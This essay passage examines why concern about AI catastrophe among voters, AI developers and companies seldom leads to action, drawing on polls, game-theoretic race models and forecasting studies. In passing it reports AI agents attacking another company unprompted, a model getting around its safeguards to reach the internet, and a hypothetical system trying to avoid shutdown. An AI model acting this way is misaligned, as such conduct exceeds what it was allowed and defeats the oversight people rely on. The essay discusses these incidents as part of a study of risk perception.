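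This does not show that their concern was insincere. One person who gives up a chatbot makes almost no difference to what AI companies build, and she may need it for her job. Someone can, without contradiction, use AI every day and want the government to make all the companies slow down.

Some people seem to have been using AI less. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 percent in February and March to 21 percent in June and July, while the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. Non-use rose most among people aged 65 and over, from 25 to 34 percent, so students' summer holidays can't be the whole explanation. The figures don't show whether worry contributed to the decline.

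There seem to be no published figures on how many people who fear an AI catastrophe have donated money to prevent one or contacted a legislator about it. Either figure would be more informative than figures on chatbot use, because donating and contacting a legislator take some effort and have little purpose except to change what happens.

### Why the concern carries so little weight

The gap between concern and votes could mean that people don't really believe what they tell pollsters. The best evidence for this is in The Argument's poll, the only one that reports the same people's answers about both extinction and their top issues. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2 percent who thought so and did. So about 7 percent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI in their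 top two, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be slightly larger or close to zero.

Many people may have been expressing a general unease rather than a careful conclusion that AI would probably kill everyone, since we would expect such a belief to affect their priorities more. Quinnipiac's results also suggest this, since 38 percent were very concerned about AI in general in March and the same share were very concerned about human survival in September. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found that only half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. The Harvard audience's answers also suggest that newcomers to the subject change their minds fairly easily.

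Voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two, contrary to The Argument's headline. A voter may rank AI third, or expect extinction only in the distant future. The poll was also taken before the September warnings, and the two answers may have become more closely related since then.

**Competing worries** explain part of the gap. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and inflation was 3.7 percent in September. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October poll. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 50 percent called the economy extremely important to their vote and 50 percent said the same of healthcare, compared with 29 percent for climate change, which came last of 11 issues. This suggests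 that voters tend to put immediate problems ahead of slower global ones, and they may treat AI catastrophe the same way. This tendency does not as easily explain why someone who expects extinction within her children's lifetime would rank it below the price of petrol.

She might do so because **no candidate gives her a choice**. If both candidates in her district ignore the subject, or both promise that AI will be safe, her fear can't help her decide between them. Voters who cared about data centres, by contrast, could act on that concern. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line against them. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to stop their construction and attacked Abbott's halt to permits as "in name only".

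Voters had much less to choose from on extinction. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence and President Trump rejected the idea, but neither man was up for election. The parties' voters also held fairly similar views of the danger. In the Politico poll, 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although people on the left were more likely to want a pause, by 58 to 44 percent. A candidate has less to gain by raising an issue on which voters mostly agree, unless the opponent is on the unpopular side.

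This explanation accounts for why fear of extinction didn't decide votes, but not for why so few people named AI as a top issue in The Argument's poll, which was about priorities rather than candidates. Data centres, unlike extinction, are also nearby and easy to see, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of having a choice.

**Rational ignorance** would explain well why people have vague fears about extinction from AI but definite views about a data centre down the road. A resident can learn from her electricity bill and the noise outside whether she minds the data centre, and in a small town her vote has a reasonable chance of affecting the result. Judging whether AI will escape human control takes far more work and would give her much less influence. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until it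 affects their own lives. His evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is suggestive, but it rests on only two industries.

The polls provide hardly any evidence for or against **avoidance**. The high levels of concern show that most Americans will admit the fear to a stranger, which counts against widespread literal denial. They don't count against other forms of denial, since people in Bygdaby also told Norgaard they were worried about the climate but left it out of their meetings. The polls also don't show whether frightened people read less about AI than people who aren't frightened and know equally little, which we would expect if the frightened people were avoiding it.

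Campaigning against data centres might be a way of coping with a larger fear about AI. Norgaard found that people managed their feelings about climate change partly by concentrating on something they could do, and a local ballot measure gives people something to do about AI. But people mostly cited water, noise and bills as their reasons for opposing data centres, and they could object to those without a hidden fear of extinction.

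## AI developers who state the risk and continue

Most voters know little about how AI systems work and have almost no influence over them. The people who build these systems know far more and could slow the work down, at least at their own company. Many of them have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and their companies have kept building it.

### What they have said

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, printed in Time, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

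Their warnings became more urgent in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

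In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. "Pacing the Frontier" does not call for a pause, as The Decoder points out, and it describes every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone. A first-day copy of the signature list, posted online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

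In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democratic countries, and then negotiating with authoritarian ones.

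Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, had just resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae notes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about nearly everything except what to do, and did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is better evidence of what someone believes, but it also leaves the company with fewer employees who are worried about the risk.

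### What they have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic has also held models back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's claim that the company delayed its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The post adds that Anthropic released one new model ten days after the September essay and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google does not appear to have slowed down either; Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

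OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced it to pause training. In September it paused training and evaluation for most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position. The two pauses show that OpenAI will stop for a problem it has already seen, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for one its staff only predict.

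Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and he proposed that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, although smaller-scale research continued.

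As Tech Trenches complains, outsiders can't easily check the delay because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. But the company had already told investors about the delay in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did move the date.

The delay is small compared with how much the work has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works twice as fast but loses six weeks of work still makes about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before.

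Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can't be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. By early December there were still no new laws.

### The case for implicatory denial

One explanation is that developers believe the danger is real but don't accept what that implies they should do. They may acknowledge it in essays and petitions and then set it aside in their daily work, much as people in the town Norgaard studied remarked on the strange weather and went on with their meetings.

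A few familiar justifications would make it easier to state the risk and continue. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Job titles might also help. The signers of the July statement include a head of safety, an alignment stress-testing lead and someone who works on "misalignment preparedness". An engineer with such colleagues could come to feel that dealing with the danger is their job, not hers. But a company that took the danger seriously would also create these jobs, and Amodei's justifications could all be correct.

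This explanation rests on an analogy with Norgaard's study. She sat in on meetings and noticed what nobody raised. Public statements can't show what goes unmentioned inside a laboratory, and METR's interviews don't show it either, because its published estimate is about the speed of development. To test the analogy, an observer would need to watch staff decide whether to train or release a model and note whether the people who signed the statement mention the danger when it could change the decision.

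The analogy is also loose, because hardly anyone in Norgaard's town discussed climate change seriously, whereas over a thousand AI employees put their concern in writing, most under their own names. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes a catastrophe much more likely. That is hard to say about one's employer, and it doesn't sound like someone keeping the subject at a distance.

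Employees who do keep quiet may have reasons other than shared norms. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of them signed anonymously. Of the first 1,134 signers in July, 267 (24 percent) also signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their careers or just disliked publicity.

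### The race and its payoffs

The signers mostly blame competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

In an example with invented numbers, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. A company earns 20 if both make the same choice, 35 if it races alone and 5 if it slows down alone. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

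| | A's earnings | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 20 | 5% | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Only A races | 35 | 25% | 35 − 25 = 10 |
| Only A slows | 5 | 25% | 5 − 25 = −20 |
| Both race | 20 | 30% | 20 − 30 = −10 |

B is in the same position, which gives the following matrix, with A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 15, 15 | −20, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −20 | −10, −10 |

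Each company does best by copying the other. If B races, A loses less by racing too. If B slows, A prefers to slow, because the extra 15 it could earn by racing alone isn't worth another 20 percentage points of risk. Two companies can therefore race towards a disaster that both would rather avoid, even if neither is deceiving itself.

Game theorists call the game in the matrix an assurance game. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a different game in which each side gains by racing even when the other slows. Which game the companies are playing depends on how much each thinks it would lose in a catastrophe.

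| Loss from a catastrophe | What A does | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | Races whatever B does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75 to 300 | Slows if B slows, races if B races | Assurance game |
| Over 300 | Slows whatever B does | Neither |

The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, A will slow if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will, so inspections and public promises might be enough. Two of the signers seem to have had this in mind. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in every laboratory, in China and America, see that the others want to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would break its promise even if it trusted B completely. If the loss were 50, for example, A would get 22.5 by racing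 alone and 17.5 by keeping its word, so an agreement would need a penalty of more than 5 for breaking it.

### When a slowdown is on offer

Both explanations imply that a company will keep developing AI while its rivals do, but they imply different behavior when everyone can slow down together.

| | Implicatory denial | An assurance race |
|---|---|---|
| While negotiating | Companies praise the idea and object to each set of terms | Companies seek terms that everyone can verify |
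| Once they agree | They carry on through exemptions | They slow, as long as they trust the others |
| If an obstacle disappears | They find another reason to continue | They have one reason fewer and become readier to slow |

The last row is probably the most useful because it compares a company's actions with the reason it gave earlier. Suppose a company says that only competition from China prevents it from slowing down, and China then accepts a slowdown that both sides can verify. If the company then says it must continue because medical research can't wait, competition was not its real reason, or at least not its only one. Cheating on an agreement would be less informative, since a company that fully acknowledged the danger would also cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

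Nobody has yet run this test. The leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September, but Amodei acknowledged that they could not coordinate unless the American government exempted them from antitrust law. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the four companies already face a suit over an alleged agreement to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies then signed an accord at the White House, but it was voluntary and left them to police themselves.

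The companies' actions so far fit the race explanation slightly better. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators, and Amodei has asked for laws that would let the government block his own company's models. However, a company gives up little by asking for a law that the president opposes. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, suspects a commercial motive, because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups can't.

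Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Competition with other developers therefore explains at most why Anthropic doesn't slow down more, not why it wouldn't stop completely if all the others did.

Some critics think the companies exaggerate what they would lose by slowing first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, because American models would be less capable. If they are right, a company or country that slows first won't be the only one slowing for long, and the −20 in the matrix is too pessimistic.

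### Continuing because they think it is right

A developer who thinks that her work makes a catastrophe less likely has a reason to continue that involves neither denial nor a race for profit. In the matrix, if slowing down reduces the danger, A should slow down even if B races, provided that A puts the loss from extinction above 300. Anyone who weighs everybody's lives against a company's earnings would surely do so. But if A is the more careful company, its withdrawal might raise the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 35 percent, because B would lead the field unchallenged. A should then keep going however bad a catastrophe would be.

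Amodei defends Anthropic's work by arguing that a careful company can set an example that competitors follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

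Amodei also admits that staying ahead accelerates the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic. Amodei has a strong financial interest in his answer, which is a reason to suspect motivated reasoning but doesn't make him wrong.

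Many employees who signed may also see less conflict with their work than their signatures suggest. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. People with these views can want a way to slow development later and keep working now without denying anything. The conflict is much greater for those who think their company's strongest model is already unsafe to release.

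### Silence in company documents

Most large companies disclose much less about AI risk than these developers do. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies for any mention of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found no mention for 32 percent of the companies, and estimated from a further random sample that the same was true of 62 percent of the largest 1,000.

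| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% |
| Misalignment, or AI acting against human goals | 2% |
| Companies or states racing at the expense of safety | 0% |

Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew it up in December 2025.

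A company may know about a risk that it doesn't mention in these documents. The sample includes Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Neither acknowledged the danger of a race, yet within months over 250 of their employees had signed a statement about it. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February, before the summer's incidents, but it is hard to believe that nobody at either company had thought of the danger by then.

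A company's silence about misalignment in its annual report doesn't show that it is avoiding the subject. Companies write these reports mainly for investors, and tend to include what could hurt their own finances. A mining company may have nothing useful to tell investors about misalignment, however serious the problem is for the world. Others may keep quiet to avoid criticism or to protect a commercial advantage. Some companies also take precautions without naming the danger. Of the 100 companies, 71 reported measures against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk. Better evidence of avoidance would be a board that turned down a free briefing on misalignment because its members expected to dislike what they heard.

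## Telling avoidance from reasoned disagreement about AI risk

A board that turns down a free briefing on misalignment may be avoiding unpleasant news, or its members may have already considered the danger and decided it is too small to justify the time. An outsider cannot tell which from the refusal alone. The same is true when a voter skips an article about AI catastrophe, or when a campaigner against AI skips one arguing that the danger is exaggerated.

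### What a motive can show

Suppose a homeowner believes her house is safe from floods because she couldn't bear to move. That is a bad reason, but the house may still be safe because it stands on a hill. Concluding from her motive that it must be in danger is the genetic fallacy, judging whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it. Likewise, a neighbour who predicts a flood because he likes being the one who warned everybody could still be right.

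Motives do matter when we have to take someone's word. If the homeowner would call her house safe wherever it stood, her opinion isn't evidence about the land, and we are as uncertain as we were before she spoke. Most people can't check the arguments about AI and have to rely on experts, so they have good reason to discount the optimism of an executive who owns shares in an AI company, but no reason to treat it as a sign of danger.

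Declining to read an argument isn't a sign of bad faith either. A physicist who gets letters every month from people claiming to have refuted Einstein will throw most of them away unread. She could miss something, but nobody has time to study every argument for a conclusion that seems very unlikely.

### Both sides make the charge

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks most people first respond to AI risk with "ridicule, denial and disbelief". According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, people like to attribute the warnings to a conspiracy or a cult because those explanations are comforting. This assumes the warnings are correct, but if they were mistaken, the same disbelief would be good judgement.

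PauseAI has better evidence in a remark by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research who took the danger seriously only late in his career. He said that he "didn't want to think too much about it", because it is hard to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous. His account of his own thinking is first-hand, but he was guessing when he added that the same was probably true of other researchers.

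Critics of extinction warnings also question the motives behind them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies use talk of extinction to draw politicians away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that several executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, and that none of them stopped work afterwards. Such a motive might explain why companies talk about extinction, but it has no bearing on whether extinction is likely. PauseAI answers that many of the scientists who warn of extinction have nothing to gain, and that the companies said almost nothing about the risk until May 2023.

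Some critics accuse believers in AI risk of a kind of avoidance too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review academic papers on existential risk from AI and find what they call strategic ignorance, in which writers leave out social complexity and objections from other disciplines. They also ask whether the risk might be a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. A commenter on a forecasting study argued that believers have a reason to be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

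### Where the arguments part

One way to judge these charges is to look at what the two sides disagree about. If sceptics were rejecting plain facts, as in literal denial, we would expect most of the dispute to be about facts. In *Why They Disagree*, first circulated in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this using 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each speaker's case into premises, including unstated ones, and to find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

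They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The table covers what they call root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Subject of the premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is already true | 19% | 39% |
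| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

The rest were about definitions. Speakers spent much of their time on present facts but disagreed about them comparatively little. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to appear along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control over a system that rewrites itself, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

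Informed people can honestly disagree about questions like these, so the study makes literal denial look unlikely among the podcast's guests. But motivated reasoning is also easiest on uncertain questions, because Kunda argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a respectable case for it. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say may differ from their private reasoning. Podcast guests also have their arguments ready, unlike most people who ignore the subject.

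### Why people react differently to the same evidence

If a sceptic and a believer read the same report and only the believer becomes more worried, the sceptic isn't necessarily avoiding the information. Suppose the sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the believer at 20 percent, and they agree that the report's findings are ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to about 1 percent and the believer to about 71 percent. The sceptic's estimate rises by less than one percentage point and the believer's by about 51, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

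People can also reasonably disagree about whether to trust a report. Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always lies, with equal probability, and it claims that an AI system has tried to avoid being switched off. A reader who thought beforehand that this was 10 percent likely should now think there is a 10 percent chance that the source is truthful. A reader who thought it 80 percent likely should put that chance at 80 percent. The first reader is applying Bayes' rule to what she already believed, though she may seem to be distrusting the source because its news is unwelcome.

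Many studies of political bias show Democrats and Republicans the same evidence and treat their different reactions as a sign of motivated reasoning. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that such designs often can't support that inference. Party loyalty usually comes with different earlier beliefs, which could also explain the different reactions. The outline of an interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe*, calls this rival explanation "plain old boring prior beliefs".

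The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment to get around this problem. It has four steps.

1. A person answers a factual question with a number that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low.
2. A computer picks a truthful source or a lying one at random, without telling her which.
3. The source tells her that the correct answer is above her number, or that it is below.
4. She estimates how likely it is that the source was the truthful one.

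She thought "above" and "below" were equally likely, so neither message should change her trust in the source, and she should still put it at 50 percent. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her politics, her earlier belief about the answer can't easily explain the difference. Thaler found this pattern on political questions. However, a careless first answer could also produce it. If she gave a number lower than she really believed, she would have good reason to find "above" more believable.

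Researchers can't use this method on AI catastrophe itself, because they need a question with a known answer. They could instead ask how many AI researchers in a past survey gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance. They would expect sceptics who want reassurance to trust a source too much when it tells them the number is lower than they think, and believers who want confirmation to do so when it tells them the number is higher.

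### A large experiment that looked for the motive

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested whether people play down climate change to excuse harming the climate. They recruited 4,000 American adults and set their predictions and methods before collecting data.

People in one group could leave a $20 donation with a climate charity or keep the money themselves. They were then unexpectedly asked how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming. A good guess could earn up to $4, so giving a convenient answer could cost them money. A control group answered the same question after dividing the $20 between two climate charities, so they had no selfishness to excuse. Another pair of groups made the same decisions about the money but then chose between two videos, one of which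 played down climate change. A fifth group knew about the videos when they decided whether to keep the $20.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected all three differences in the table to be above zero.

| Outcome | With the motive or excuse | Without it | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists out of 100 thought to doubt human causes | 33.3 | 35.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 to 0.8 |
| Chose the video that played down climate change | 49.7% | 51.5% | −1.7 | −6.7 to 3.2 |
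| Kept the $20 | 44.0% | 41.1% | +2.9 | −2.0 to 7.8 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from chance, and two are in the opposite direction from what was expected. The result on beliefs is the most informative, because even the upper end of its range would be a shift of less than one scientist in 100.

One possible reason is that the temptation was weak. Only one in ten participants received extra payment, and in the groups asked about scientists only one of two decisions counted, so keeping the $20 was worth $1 on average. People whose livelihood depends on oil have far more money at stake. An effect may also have been hidden. About 59 percent left the donation alone, and Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that doing so may have made some of them take climate change more seriously, masking an opposite shift among those who took the money. They found some sign of this, but only in analyses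 they had not planned.

They suggest that harming the climate may be so socially acceptable that nobody needs an excuse for it, or that the motive that matters may be loyalty to a group. Republicans in the control group estimated the number of doubting scientists at 13 higher than Democrats did, but Tappin and colleagues would point out that this gap could come from beliefs they already held. The experiment also didn't test dread.

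The study therefore doesn't rule out a motive for climate denial. But its careful test didn't find one, even though the scientific consensus is nearly unanimous and the suspected motive is obvious. Anyone who makes the same accusation about AI, where experts disagree, needs at least as good a test before treating the accusation as established.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that could change their minds.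 The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, gives their median answers.

| | Sceptics (11 people) | Concerned (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
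| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

A refusal to look can't explain the sceptics' low estimates. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Many sceptics thought even their own estimates were worryingly high. The two groups also agreed on much despite their different headline estimates. Both expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance of severe harm eventually, but the sceptics spread that chance over a thousand years.

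The discussion may have had little to do with the small shifts in the estimates, because many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In an earlier and larger tournament, neither side changed its estimates much over four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments.

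The two groups started from different assumptions, so their continued disagreement isn't necessarily stubbornness. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group by observing that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's result that perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other thinks, but notes that real people rarely share those assumptions. To get from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and discussion seldom supplies evidence that strong.

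People also often finish such projects without clearly changing their minds. In interviews for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive answer would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But one of the strongest cruxes would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points on average. Another informative crux for both groups was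 whether their own peers would change their minds, which may reflect sensible reliance on other people's judgement or the influence of group loyalty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* checked 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. These results don't show that either group has better judgement, but they are slight evidence against low risk estimates that depend on AI advancing slowly. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions that resolve in 2030 should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views about long-term risks.

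A crux is useful for detecting avoidance because a person names it before she knows the answer. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is different from copying oneself or avoiding shutdown, so a sceptic could study it and keep a low estimate of the risk. But if she had said that only demonstrations would persuade her and then refused to read about this one, we would have some reason to suspect avoidance.

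### Reasons for a low estimate

People who have looked closely at AI risk give several reasons for thinking a catastrophe unlikely. The table lists some from the podcast debates and the forecasting project, with the kind of evidence that should weaken each.

| Reason | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a credible path to superintelligence soon | Steady progress on the abilities that current systems lack |
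| AI will improve gradually, leaving time for countermeasures | Sudden jumps in ability, or safeguards that repeatedly fail |
| People design AI, so it won't have the drives that make animals dangerous | Systems that pursue goals nobody gave them |
| Killing every human would be very difficult | New weapons that are cheap and easy to copy |
| Society will respond as the danger grows | Clear warnings followed by no effective response |
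| Long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong | A good record for such arguments on other subjects |

People who disagree moderately about each step toward a catastrophe can end up with overall estimates more than two hundred times apart. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. If each has a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the catastrophe has about a 0.1 percent chance. If each has a 75 percent chance, the catastrophe has about a 24 percent chance. These results happen to be close to the two groups' starting estimates.

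The concerned group answered that survival also requires many things to go right. If survival depended on five steps, each with a 75 percent chance of success, its probability would be only 24 percent. The calculation can't show who is right, because both sides can break the future into steps that suit their conclusion. One commenter on the project suggested that the concerned group used long arguments only because they had to explain why the future would differ from the past. Another replied that positions that are hard to argue for are usually false.

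Bareis and colleagues give a different reason for doubt, arguing that much of the published case for existential risk is poor. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers closely. They found bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or sentience. One paper stipulated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". A reader who met the subject through papers like that would have good reason to put it aside.

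But we can learn little about strong arguments from a review of weak ones. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their search excluded the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate this debate. The search also ended before the incidents of 2026. They also argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. That is a reason to be very unsure about the risk, not to think it is tiny, and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent isn't very unsure.

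### Three people who decline to read

Vera, Omar and Ruth have each declined to read a long report that would settle whether a threat is real. As in the earlier decision example, each of them would lose 100 if the threat is real, and protection that costs 30 would prevent the whole loss.

The information would save each person 70 if the threat were real. Vera and Omar put the chance of that at 20 percent, so the information is worth 14 to each of them. Vera has a free evening, but she dreads bad news so much that finding out would cause her distress equal to 16 on average. Omar feels no dread, but reading would take time worth 16 to him. Ruth puts the chance at 0.1 percent, so the information is worth only 0.07 to her, and reading would take time worth 2.

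The table shows what each person does when a researcher changes the offer. The short version is a tenth as long and just as informative. The numbers are each person's net gain from reading.

| Offer | Vera (dread) | Omar (busy) | Ruth (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long report | Declines (−2) | Declines (−2) | Declines (−1.9) |
| A short version | Declines (−2) | Reads (+12.4) | Declines (−0.1) |
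| The long report, with a payment of 3 | Reads (+1) | Reads (+1) | Reads (+1.1) |
| The long report, with a remedy that also ends the worry | Reads (+14) | Declines (−2) | Declines (−1.9) |
| An equally long report that promises good news | Reads | Declines | Declines |

Shortening the report changes only Omar's answer, because only he refused over the time it would take. Offering a remedy or good news changes only Vera's, because only she refused out of dread. Ruth accepts only the money, which fits someone who thinks the report has nothing to tell her.

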